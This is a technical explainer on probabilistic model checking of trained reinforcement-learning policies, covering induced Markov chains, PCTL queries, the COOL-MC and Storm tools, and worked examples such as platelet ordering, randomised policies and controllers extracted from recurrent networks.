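# Probabilistic model checking of trained reinforcement-learning policies

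## Policies, environment models and the question being asked

Probabilistic model checking is a set of techniques for calculating how likely a system with random behaviour is to do a particular thing, such as fail within an hour or deliver a message on time. Computer scientists worked out the basic theory in the 1980s, and Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, mention later uses ranging from airbag controllers to cardiac pacemakers. More recently, researchers have applied the same techniques to controllers trained by machine learning. They combine a trained controller with a model of its environment and calculate the probability that the combined system fails or reaches a goal.

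Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that produces such controllers. A program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a rule (usually a neural network today) that maps an observation to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets keep for only about five days, so large orders lead to waste and small ones to shortages. The network receives eight numbers (the weekday, the stock in each of five age classes, the order on its way and the phase of the day) and selects one of 31 order sizes.

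A policy's probability of failure depends on its environment. An ordering rule that is safe when demand is steady may be dangerous when demand is erratic. Calculating the probability therefore requires an environment model, a mathematical description of the world the policy acts in. The standard choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. That distribution depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include any relevant history. In the blood-bank model, the state contains the stock, the action is the order, and the randomness comes from daily demand, which averages about 8 units on a Wednesday and 1.75 on a Saturday.

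A Markov chain has no choice of actions, and each state has a single distribution over next states. Kwiatkowska and her co-authors give the example of a robot that moves at random on a grid of six cells. From its first cell it moves south with probability 0.4, east with 0.35 and south-east with 0.05, and it stays put with 0.2. A fixed policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain, because it determines the action in every state. Any question about how safe the policy is in that environment then becomes a question about the chain's runs, which are the sequences of states it can pass through.

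### A four-state example

Gross also prints a toy MDP, small enough to work through by hand, in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic models. Runs start in state 0, which has two available actions, while state 1 has only one. State 2 is the goal and state 3 is the failure (labeled "empty" in the listing, as in an empty stock). A run that enters either of them stays there.

| State | Action | Next state, with probability |
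|---|---|---|
| 0 | a0 | state 1 (0.7), goal (0.3) |
| 0 | a1 | state 1 (0.4), failure (0.6) |
| 1 | a0 | goal (0.8), failure (0.2) |
| 2, goal | end | goal (1) |
| 3, failure | end | failure (1) |

Only state 0 offers a choice of action. A policy that always takes the same action there induces one of two Markov chains, and the task is to find the probability of failure in each.

### Stating the requirement

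"How often it fails" is still ambiguous. It could mean failing ever, within a year, or before the job is done, and the answers differ. Researchers specify the meaning in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language whose statements set a limit on the probability that a run meets a condition. Most work on policies uses three of its operators.

The operator F ("eventually") means that a run enters a given set of states at some point, and the probability of this is called a reachability probability. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must not collide, for which P≤0.01 [F collision] requires that the probability of ever colliding be at most 0.01.

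The step-bounded version, F≤k, covers only the first k steps, and k is the horizon. *COOL-MC* uses P≤0.05 [F≤200 empty], which requires the probability that the blood bank runs out of stock within 200 steps to be at most 5%. The model uses one step for each day's order and another for that day's demand, so 200 steps are 100 days. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a simpler example, in which an agent must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps.

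The operator U ("until") means that one condition holds at every step until another becomes true. P≥0.99 [not collision U goal] requires the robot to reach its goal without colliding on the way, with probability at least 0.99. The probability of doing so is called a reach-avoid probability. This requirement is stricter than the collision limit, since a robot that never moves meets that limit but never reaches the goal.

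A reachability probability never decreases as the horizon lengthens. For the trained blood-bank policy, it grew by about 11% for every 25 steps that Gross added between 150 and 400. In a finite chain where failure is reachable from every state, the probability of eventually failing is exactly 1 under any policy, so it does not distinguish good policies from bad ones. A bounded probability means little unless the horizon is reported with it.

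### Solving for the probability

Let T be the set of target states (here, the failure) and let x(s) be the probability that a run starting in state s ever enters T. Katoen, in *Model Checking Meets Probability*, gives three rules that fix the value for every state:

- x(s) = 1 if s is in T;
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to T;
- otherwise x(s) = Σ P(s,t) · x(t), the sum over all next states t, where P(s,t) is the probability of moving from s to t.

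For a finite chain, these equations have exactly one solution. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) states this as a theorem. The second rule is needed because without it, the equation for the example's goal state, which leads only to itself, would be x = x, and any number would satisfy it.

In the four-state example, the failure state has value 1 and the goal state has value 0. State 1 has value 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.2. If the policy picks a0 in state 0, the failure probability is 0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.14. If it picks a1, the failure probability is 0.4 · 0.2 + 0.6 · 1 = 0.68. All other runs end in the goal, with probability 0.86 under a0 and 0.32 under a1.

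Working backwards like this is possible because the example has no loops. Katoen's example, Knuth and Yao's method of simulating a six-sided die with coin tosses, does have loops, since some tosses send the process back to an earlier state. To find the chance of rolling a four, the relevant equations are x(s0) = ½ x(s2), x(s2) = ½ x(s5) + ½ x(s6), x(s5) = ½ and x(s6) = ½ x(s2). The values of s2 and s6 depend on each other, so they have to be solved together, which gives x(s2) = 1/3 and x(s0) = 1/6, the correct probability for a fair die. Computers solve such systems with thousands of unknowns. Direct elimination takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states, so tools for large chains usually approximate the solution iteratively.

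The other two operators need only small changes. For a horizon of k steps, one starts with 1 in the target states and 0 elsewhere, then applies the weighted sum k times, holding the target at 1. In the example, the policy that picks a0 has a failure probability of 0 within one step and 0.14 within two, while the policy that picks a1 has a failure probability of 0.6 within one step. For "until", every state that satisfies neither condition gets the value 0. For instance, the probability of reaching the goal without passing through state 1 is 0.3 under a0 and 0 under a1.

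If the same calculation uses the best action in each state instead of the policy's action, it gives the best probability that any policy could achieve in that MDP, which serves as a benchmark. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) does this for a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. The policy with the highest chance of winning the game picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.773, whereas a policy optimised for picking the cherries does so with probability 0.912. In the four-state example, the minimum is 0.14, which a policy that picks a0 already achieves.

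### Why average reward is not enough

Developers normally judge a policy by running it in a simulator and averaging the reward. Gross notes that earlier reinforcement-learning work on platelet ordering relied on simulated cost alone. His own policy reached a best average reward of −47.13. The reward falls by 5 for each unit of unmet demand and by 1 for each unit that expires, so a penalty of 47 could be 47 expired units and no shortage, or nine missing units and two expired ones, which a hospital would not regard as equivalent.

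In the induced chain, the policy runs out of stock within 200 steps with probability 0.029, a risk that the average does not show. The minimum for any policy in the model is about 3 in 10 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a policy that only has to prevent stockouts can order without regard to waste, but the gap is still enormous. An "until" query shows that with probability 0.015 the stock falls to zero without first dropping below five units, so about half of all stockouts come with no low-stock warning to the staff.

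An average can be misleading even when the reward measures a single thing. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a repeated bet that is equally likely to raise the player's money by 50% or cut it by 40%. The expected gain is 5% per round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the starting sum, so the mean is up by about 10% but the player has a 75% chance of having lost money. With more rounds, the mean keeps growing while the chance of being ahead approaches zero. Policies trained on the game with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, also lost money.

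*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) explains that the expected reward equals the probability of reaching the goal if the reward is 1 on entering the goal and 0 otherwise, and later rewards count as much as early ones. In the four-state example it would be 0.86 or 0.32. Rewards used in training seldom have this form, because they add up several penalties and usually discount later rewards. A penalty for collisions trades them off against progress but cannot enforce a limit on how likely they are. Testing can also miss rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs will be absent from 1,000 test runs about nine times in ten.

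### One decision or a whole run

There is a large body of work on proving properties of neural networks, but most of it addresses a narrower question than policy verification does. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one step or many, and how strong their guarantees are. It also records whether each method works on a trained policy without substantial reformulation. For safety, the most important distinction is whether a method covers one step or many.

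A step-wise check covers one decision of the network. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, the policy fails if some input in X produces an output in Y. The survey's example is a robot with a laser range sensor that can move forward, left or right. X contains the sensor readings for an obstacle straight ahead and all readings that differ from them by a small amount of noise, and Y contains the outputs that rank "forward" highest. The check needs no environment model. Some solvers search X for an input that produces an unsafe output, which is useful for debugging but can take time exponential in the size of the network. Others bound the network's output over all of X at once, which is faster, but the bounds may be too loose to determine whether the policy passes. Related methods find all the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs, so that developers know where to retrain.

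A multi-step check covers the policy and the environment together. For the same robot, the requirement is that no run from a given set of starting positions enters a collision state. This takes far more computation, and there is correspondingly little work on it. Only three entries in the survey's table of methods are multi-step, and Marzari and colleagues report that no standard benchmarks exist for such checks.

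Either kind of check can pass a policy that the other rejects. A step-wise check that forbids a1 in state 0 would pass the better policy of the four-state example, which still fails in 14% of its runs because the remaining risk comes from what the environment does after a sound decision. Small errors also accumulate over a run, so a policy with an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making one within 1,000 steps. Conversely, a step-wise check can reject a policy for a bad decision in a state that the policy never reaches.

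Whole-run checks need probabilities as well. The survey defines its robot requirement for an environment without randomness, where a policy either can collide or cannot. By that standard, both policies in the four-state example fail because each has at least one run that ends in state 3. A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a probability of 0.14 from one of 0.68.

### Ways to get the number

A model with four states can be solved by hand, but realistic models have far more, often infinitely many. Researchers have developed four main methods for finding the probability in such models. The methods differ in what they need and what they return. All of them take the environment model as given, so any error in it carries over into the result.

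- Exact calculation needs a finite MDP with every transition probability written down, and a policy that a program can query in each state that runs can reach. COOL-MC, the software behind the blood-bank study, builds the induced chain in this way and hands it to the model checker Storm, which solves the equations up to a small numerical error.
- Bounded calculation returns a lower and an upper limit. It suits continuous states or transition probabilities that are known only roughly, and it needs a description of the dynamics and the noise, plus limits on what the network can output across a whole region of states. Volk and colleagues show how wide the limits can get: when they let each face of the die in the fruit game have a probability anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36, the best chance of winning went from 0.63 to somewhere between 0.43 and 0.80.
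- Sampling needs a model that a computer can run many times, and it treats the policy as a black box that supplies actions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes this approach, statistical model checking, as a way round models too large to build in full. It yields an estimate with a stated error and confidence level, so there remains a small chance that the true value lies outside the stated range.
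- Certification needs the dynamics and the noise in explicit form and a supermartingale certificate, a function of the state that falls on average along runs and so proves a bound on a reach-avoid probability. The function is often a second neural network, and a verifier then has to confirm that it has the required property throughout the relevant region of states.

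## Building the exact Markov chain of a trained policy

The exact method needs every state that a policy can reach and the probability of each move between them. One way to get these is to write out the whole MDP and delete every action that the policy does not take, but the whole MDP is often too large to store. In 2022 Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez released COOL-MC, which builds the induced Markov chain one state at a time without storing the rest of the MDP.

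### From a network to a chain

The user first writes the environment in PRISM. A PRISM model consists of variables with limited ranges and commands that change them. The first command of the four-state example reads:

`[a0] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2);`

The guard, the part before the arrow, allows action a0 only when the variable s equals 0. The rest sets s to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 2 with probability 0.3. A page of such commands can describe millions of states, and a program can compute the successors of any single state without listing the others.

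The policy can be trained in the PRISM model, which COOL-MC wraps as a training environment, or in a separate simulator written for OpenAI Gym, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning. COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between the separate simulator and the PRISM model, so the two may not agree. The resulting probability describes the policy's behavior in the PRISM model.

COOL-MC then works as follows:

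1. It starts with the initial state.
2. It feeds the state's variables to the network and reads off the action.
3. It looks up the next states to which that action can lead, and records each with its probability.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every next state that it has not met before, until no new state appears.
5. It passes the finished chain and the PCTL requirement to Storm, which solves the equations.

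The search also stops at any state that already settles the requirement. If the question is whether a run ever fails, the search doesn't need to explore what happens after a failure.

In the four-state example, the search starts in state 0. If the policy network returns a0 there, the search finds state 1 and the goal. State 1 leads to the goal and the failure state, neither of which leads anywhere else. The chain has all four states of the MDP but six transitions instead of eight, because the search never follows a1. Storm would return 0.14, the value from the hand calculation.

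The search ends only if the number of reachable states is finite. PRISM ensures this by limiting the range of each variable. In other modelling languages, the user has to ensure it, since a counter that can grow without limit keeps producing new states. Volk and colleagues mention that Stormvogel, a Python library for building such models, has a configurable limit on the number of states for this reason.

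### Why the network's architecture does not matter

COOL-MC only queries the network for an action in a given state. It does not read the weights, so the number of layers and the type of neuron do not matter. The 2022 version could check a policy stored as a table as well as networks with four layers of 512 neurons. Other approaches must translate the network into constraints for a solver. Gross and his co-authors cite one such method, by Bacci and Parker, for continuous environments. The translation restricts the kinds of network it can handle.

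Two networks with different weights produce the same chain if they choose the same action in every reachable state. In work on weight-space programming, Gross had large language models write a network's weights as numbers, without training, and COOL-MC checked the resulting networks in the usual way. A larger network takes longer to query, and the tool queries it once for each reachable state. The size of the environment therefore limits the method far more than the size of the network does.

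The network does have to return the same single action whenever it receives the same state. Otherwise step 2 has no definite answer.

The chain also omits states that the policy never reaches, so the share of states in which a network acts optimally can be a poor guide to how well it performs the task. In one test environment from Gross's weight-space study, a taxi must complete two jobs without running out of fuel. Two of the networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the relevant states, yet they completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes lay in states that did not affect the outcome. Another network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met a stricter fuel requirement with probability 0. Gross also checked the six networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 on three jobs. Four of them succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0.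 The two-job check could not have shown this difference, because its chain ends before a third job starts.

### Why the chain is smaller than the MDP

The chain is smaller because it keeps only one action per state, which removes transitions, and omits states the policy never reaches. The saving from omitting states varies greatly in the 2022 paper's measurements, all of which Gross and his co-authors ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

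| Environment | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions | Build time (s) | Check time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 152 | 14 | 34 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 4.78 | 0 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 | 0.3 | 0 |
| James Bond (Atari) | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
| Collision avoidance, 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
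| Collision avoidance, 11×11 | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision avoidance, 12×12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

The taxi policy visits about 3% of the states in its MDP, and the stock-market policy visits less than 1%. In collision avoidance, an agent shares a 10×10 grid with two moving obstacles. The chain has 100³ = 1,000,000 states, one for each joint position of the three objects, so the policy rules out almost no states. It does reduce the number of transitions by a factor of about four, in line with the agent's four actions. This reduction was enough for Storm to handle the chain, although it ran out of memory on the full MDP.

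In the Frozen Lake task, an agent crosses a slippery 4×4 grid to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. It moves in its chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Gross and his co-authors trained a deep network in OpenAI Gym for 100,000 episodes and then checked it in a PRISM model of the same lake. The policy falls into a hole with probability 0.18, so it reaches the frisbee with probability 0.82. According to the weight-space study, no policy can do better than 0.822.

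Storm returns a value for every state, so the result also shows where the risk lies. The agent falls into a hole from only one cell, where the policy steers towards a hole. The reward is 1 for reaching the frisbee and 0 otherwise, and the best average over 100 episodes in training was only 0.56. This is probably lower than Storm's result because the learning algorithm explores by taking random actions at least a tenth of the time, whereas the chain contains only the actions that the finished network prefers.

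### Where the method runs out

On the 12×12 collision grid, COOL-MC spent almost two hours building the chain, and Storm then failed to check it. The grid has only 44% more cells than the 10×10 version, but the chain has three times as many states, because the numbers of possible positions for the three objects multiply. A third obstacle on the 10×10 grid could raise the count from one million to 100 million.

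Building the chain takes much longer than checking it. On the 10×10 grid, checking took 226 seconds and building took 3,106 seconds, or about three milliseconds per state. At that rate, a chain with a billion states would take more than a month to build, even with enough memory.

For these grids, the query was the expected number of steps until a collision. The equations resemble those for reachability. The expected time is 0 in a target state, and in any other state it is 1 plus the average of the next states' expected times, weighted by their transition probabilities. In the four-state example, the expected time until a run reaches the goal or failure state is 1 + 0.7 · 1 = 1.7 steps under a0 and 1.4 steps under a1. Storm computed 470.73 steps for the 10×10 grid and 546.18 for the 11×11 grid. Both values are finite, so the agent eventually collides with probability 1.

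These numbers measure the tool more than the policy, because Gross and his co-authors trained the network on a much smaller grid with no slipping, then checked it on large grids where the agent's moves fail a tenth of the time.

When the real environment is too large, Gross proposes writing a small PRISM model that keeps its essential structure and checking the policy there. He calls this model a "debugging harness" in a 2026 study of a policy that schedules maintenance for a network of bridges. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes, because a policy that behaves badly in a simple version of its task deserves a closer look. However, a low failure probability in the small model does not establish a low one in the large environment unless someone shows how the two relate.

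### The blood bank in full

The platelet-ordering study is the most complete recent example of the procedure. Gross adapted its model from one by Haijema and colleagues, who used data from a regional blood bank in the north-east of the Netherlands where demand was about 144 platelet pools a week. One unit in the model stands for four pools, and the blood bank can hold at most 30 units.

In each day's order step, the policy can order any number of units that keeps the total at or below 30, except at weekends, when it can only order 0. In the demand step, the model draws demand from a Poisson distribution with that weekday's average, capped at 20 units. The blood bank issues its oldest units first and discards any that have reached their last day. The remaining units age by a day, and the order arrives the next morning.

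Suppose the blood bank holds 15 units on a Tuesday: 2 on their last day, 3 with two days left, 4 with four days left and 6 fresh ones. The policy orders 10, and hospitals ask for 4. The blood bank hands out the 2 oldest units and 2 of the next 3. On Wednesday it has 21 units: 1 on its last day, 4 with three days left, 6 with four days left and 10 fresh ones. A different demand could have left a different stock, so each demand step has up to 21 possible outcomes. Each order step has only one, because the policy chooses the order.

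The eight variables have about 12.4 billion possible combinations of values. The limit on total stock and the daily routine exclude nearly all of them, leaving 1,684,220 states and 20,369,593 transitions in the full MDP. Gross trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons using PPO for 25,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. Under that policy, the chain for the stockout query has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions, about 0.3% of the states and 0.2% of the transitions in the full MDP. The chain for the query about a full store has slightly fewer states, 5,115, because the search stops at different states.

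Besides the stockout probability of 0.029 and the "until" result of 0.015, Gross calculated a probability of 0.0105 that the policy fills the store to its limit of 30 within 200 steps. He treats a full store as a warning sign of waste.

Storm could calculate the minimum stockout probability over all policies, about 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, only because this MDP still fits into memory. The trained policy's stockout probability is roughly 90 million times higher. The minimum probability of a full store is exactly 0, but this is uninformative because a blood bank that never orders never fills up.

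In all of these numbers, a state counts as empty if the total stock is 0 after the morning's delivery. A blood bank with 8 units in stock and 5 on order that faces a demand for 12 leaves four requests unmet, but it opens the next day with 5 units and does not count as empty. Conversely, if demand exactly uses up the stock and no order is on the way, the next morning counts as empty even though every patient got platelets. The figure of 2.9% is therefore not the probability that a patient goes without platelets. A policy that ordered at least one unit every weekday could find the store empty only on a Sunday or Monday morning, which helps explain how the minimum can be so low.

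If the full MDP is small enough to build, it can also be used to check the software. A policy's probability must lie between the lowest and highest values that any policy can reach, which are 0.14 and 0.68 in the four-state example. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) made this comparison on a model of intensive-care treatment and found the results consistent. This is some evidence that the construction also works in environments where only the chain fits into memory, though a wrong value could also lie within the range.

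### When the network picks an unavailable action

A network usually has one output for each action in the model, and the policy takes the action with the largest output. The policy can therefore choose an action whose guard is false in the current state. For example, the platelet network has an output for an order of 12 units even when there is room for only 10.

When the policy chooses an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order, as Gross explains in the weight-space study. Without a substitute, the chain would have a state with no outgoing transitions. The alphabetical rule is arbitrary. In a driving model with the actions accelerate, brake and steer, an invalid attempt to steer would become acceleration wherever accelerating is possible.

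In the platelet model, the rule would replace any order that is too large with pr0, the action that orders nothing. With one unit in stock, an order of 30 would exceed the limit by one, so the rule would cancel it in a state where an order is most urgent. An employee would presumably reduce the order to 29 instead. At weekends the replacement does no harm, because ordering nothing is the only option.

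The computed probability therefore applies to the network together with the substitution rule. If the blood bank's software trims large orders, raises an error or repeats the previous day's order, the deployed system has a different Markov chain and may have a different stockout probability. For the result to apply, the deployed system has to follow the same rule, or the developers have to build the rule it actually uses into the model before checking it. One common alternative is to ignore the outputs for unavailable actions and take the best of the others, which at least preserves the network's ranking.

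Under this rule, renaming the actions in the PRISM file changes their alphabetical order and can change the computed probability, even though the network and the environment stay the same. Counting the reachable states in which the substitution happens would show whether it matters for a given policy. In the weight-space study, Gross gave the language models a list of these states so that they could correct the network.

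### What "exact" means

Gross reports that the policy in the bridge study has a failure probability of 3.55% and calls this an exact guarantee rather than an estimate from simulated runs. It is exact in the sense that the calculation covers every run of the chain, including very rare ones. Some digits may still be wrong, because Storm normally uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and solves most unbounded queries by iterating until the result seems precise enough.

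Volk and colleagues show how the stopping point affects the result for their fruit-picking game. The best chance of winning came out as 0.6314 at Storm's default precision of one in a million, and as 0.5815 when they loosened the precision to 0.1. Three different algorithms run at the default precision gave answers that agreed to about six decimal places.

Such agreement is reassuring, but a simple stopping test can give a badly wrong answer on chains that change very slowly. Suppose that on each step a state moves to a failure state with probability one in ten million, moves to a goal with the same probability, and otherwise stays put. The chance of eventually failing is one half. A calculation that starts from 0 and stops once a round changes the value by less than one millionth would stop after the first round, with an answer of one ten-millionth. Some algorithms avoid this by also confirming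 an upper bound on the answer, including optimistic value iteration, one of the three that Volk and colleagues ran.

Step-bounded queries do not have this problem, because the calculation ends after exactly k rounds and only rounding error remains. The blood-bank queries are step-bounded. The minimum of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ would mean little if it had come from an unbounded calculation at Storm's default precision of one in a million, which is thousands of times larger.

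Numerical error can also decide whether a policy passes a requirement when the computed probability is very close to the limit. In the weight-space study, Gross tested whether a network reached the best possible probability, and set the threshold 0.0001 below the optimum so that a rounding difference in Storm could not make an optimal network fail.

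## Policies that randomise, remember or act in groups

The 2022 construction needs a policy that returns one fixed action for each state, which many trained policies do not. PPO, the algorithm behind the blood-bank policy, trains a network to output a probability for every action, and during training the program samples its action from these probabilities. Other policies carry a memory from one step to the next, and some tasks involve several agents, each with its own network. An induced Markov chain still exists in these cases, but it takes more work to build and is often much larger.

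### Policies that choose at random

If a policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the chain moves from s to t with probability

P(s,t) = Σ π(a|s) · P(s,a,t),

where the sum covers all actions and P(s,a,t) is the environment's probability of moving from s to t after action a. Suppose that in state 0 of the four-state example the policy takes a0 80% of the time and a1 20% of the time. The chain then moves from state 0 to

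- state 1 with probability 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.64;
- the goal with probability 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.24;
- the failure state with probability 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12.

State 1 fails with probability 0.2, so the policy's failure probability is 0.64 · 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.248.

This equals 0.8 · 0.14 + 0.2 · 0.68, the weighted average of the results for the two fixed policies. Averaging works here only because a run passes through state 0 once. If a state recurs, the policy draws a new action on every visit. For example, a robot beside a ledge might step off with probability 0.01 at each time step and otherwise stay put. Averaging the two fixed policies gives a 1% chance of a fall, but the robot is certain to fall eventually.

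The 2022 version of COOL-MC took the most probable action in every state, which gives 0.14 in the four-state example, little more than half the true figure. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this a deterministic safety estimate. Their program instead includes every action with a probability above zero, weights the transitions by those probabilities and passes the resulting chain to Storm. They compared the results with the deterministic estimate and with a check of the whole MDP, which ignores the policy and gives the highest probability any policy could reach. All three test policies were trained with PPO.

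| Query | Most probable action only | Randomised policy | Whole MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2 s) |

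In Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, a policy that always takes the network's most probable action never collides, but one that samples its actions from the same network is certain to collide eventually. The query has no step limit, so a tiny recurring risk like that of the robot on the ledge would be enough to produce this result. A step-bounded query would have shown how quickly the risk builds up, but Gross and Spieker give none for this game.

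Developers often turn sampling off after training, so that the deployed policy always takes the most probable action. The deterministic figure is then the right one, but it can badly understate the risk if the deployed policy samples.

Randomisation also removes much of the reduction in states that makes the exact method practical. In all three tests, the randomised policy's chain has as many states as the whole MDP. Randomised policy networks usually give every action some probability, however small, so the policy can reach any state that the MDP can. If the blood-bank policy sampled its orders, its chain could grow from 5,209 states to all 1,684,220. Ignoring very unlikely actions would shrink the chain, and counting the ignored probability first as failure and then as safe would give upper and lower limits on the failure probability. With continuous states, the action probabilities also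 vary within each region, and a verifier can only bound them.

### Noise inside the policy

The same sum can account for faults in the hardware that runs a policy. A quantum policy uses a quantum circuit instead of a neural network, and measuring the circuit yields a random action. Hardware errors change the action probabilities. In *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (December 2025), Gross calculated these probabilities for small simulated circuits with a chosen type and rate of error, then built the chain as usual.

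Without noise, the quantum policies did slightly worse than ordinary networks. For instance, they crossed the road in Freeway with probability 0.621, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary networks. Errors that flip quantum bits lowered the success rate in every task. However, a low rate of amplitude damping, in which quantum bits lose energy, raised the success rate in a small skiing task to 27% above the ordinary network's 0.45.

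This improvement may only mean that a disturbance can help a poor policy. The noise-free quantum policy for Frozen Lake reaches the frisbee with probability 0.03, whereas the network in the 2022 COOL-MC study reached it with probability 0.82. The chains have only 7 to 496 states. The method cannot represent errors that change over time, because a Markov chain's probabilities depend only on the current state. The result is an approximation on real hardware, where the true noise is unknown.

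### Policies with memory

A policy needs memory when it cannot observe the full state. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP with a function O that assigns an observation to each state. States with the same observation look identical to the policy.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves on a grid of four columns and three rows and can detect only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays put. To avoid the unsafe cells, the robot has to move right three times and then go up and down between two safe cells forever. It cannot see which column it is in, so its policy has to count the moves.

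A finite-state controller can do this. It consists of a finite set of memory nodes and a table that gives, for each node and observation, an action and the next node. Four nodes are enough for the robot. Its position no longer determines its next move, however. In the third column, the controller moves the robot right after two attempts but up after three, when one of the attempts has failed. The chain must therefore range over pairs (s,n) of an environment state and a memory node. For a controller that may also randomise, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the transition probability as

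P((s,n),(t,m)) = μ(m|n,z) · Σ π(a|n,z) · P(s,a,t),

where z = O(s) is the observation and μ(m|n,z) is the probability that the controller moves from node n to node m. This is the earlier sum with an extra factor for the memory.

The robot's chain has at most 12 · 4 = 48 states, and Storm can solve it like any other chain. The probability that all three moves to the right succeed is 0.9³ = 0.729, so the robot stays safe forever with at least that probability.

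Trained policies with memory are usually recurrent neural networks, which store their memory as a list of real numbers, the hidden state, and update it after each observation. The hidden state can take infinitely many values, though only finitely many can occur within a fixed horizon. In the worst case, each sequence of observations produces a different one. With three possible observations, 20 steps allow about 3.5 billion sequences. Language models used as policies have the same problem.

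Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, avoid this by turning the network into a finite-state controller:

1. They insert a small extra network that compresses the hidden state to B numbers and rounds each one to −1, 0 or 1. The memory can then take at most 3^B values, or 27 if B is 3.
2. They run the modified network in the POMDP and record each memory value, the action, the next observation and the next memory value.
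3. They turn the record into a table of memory updates, and read the action probabilities off the network for each memory value and observation.
4. They build the chain over pairs of states and memory values and check the requirement on it.

If the controller fails the check, the model checker supplies counterexamples, which are runs or parts of the model that show the violation. Carr and colleagues then measure how evenly the controller spreads its probability over the actions at critical states, which helps them decide whether to allow more memory values or retrain the network on new data. They report results within 2% of the optimal values on their benchmarks, and developed the approach further in a 2021 journal article.

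### What the extracted controller leaves out

The check in step 4 proves a property of the controller, but the original network may behave differently. Rounding can merge hidden states that lead to different actions, and the table contains only the memory updates that occurred in simulation. It may be missing rare sequences of observations, and failures often happen on such sequences.

Small disagreements between the network and the controller accumulate over a run, just as small errors do. If the two pick different actions with probability 0.1% at each step, their failure probabilities over 200 steps could differ by up to 18 percentage points, which is much larger than a failure probability like the blood bank's 2.9%. Simulation can estimate the disagreement rate but does not prove a limit on it.

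The simplest remedy is to deploy the controller instead of the network. If the controller passes a model check, it has a formal guarantee of its own, and the only possible loss is in performance. Chakraborty and colleagues write that controllers extracted from recurrent networks come without formal guarantees, which is true of the extraction step but not of a controller that has passed a model check.

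LEXPOP, a method by Hudák and colleagues, trains a recurrent network with PPO in a fast simulator, extracts a controller from it and uses Storm to calculate the controller's value. Like COOL-MC, the extraction only queries the network. The network's own value can only be estimated from simulated runs. LEXPOP also handles cases where several POMDPs could describe the environment. After each extraction, a second tool finds the POMDP in which the controller does worst, and the next round of training includes it. Hudák and colleagues report better results than existing POMDP solvers on problems with large state spaces.

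Chakraborty and colleagues build a controller without using a trained network. Finding a controller that stays safe with more than a given probability is undecidable for POMDPs, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. But the time needed to check a given controller grows only polynomially with the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. Their method, CPLUS, uses a planning program to choose actions after particular sequences of observations and generalises these choices into a controller, which Storm then checks. If the check fails, CPLUS uses the failing runs to find where the controller differs from the planner, corrects it and tries again.

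In a corridor task where the robot must move right 50 times and then down, CPLUS found a verified controller with 53 nodes in 139 seconds. PAYNT, a tool that searches through possible controllers, found none in 600 seconds, and Storm's POMDP solver needed about a second. On 20×20 grids with a required safety probability of 0.5, CPLUS failed on all five test cases, while PAYNT solved four of them with single-node controllers.

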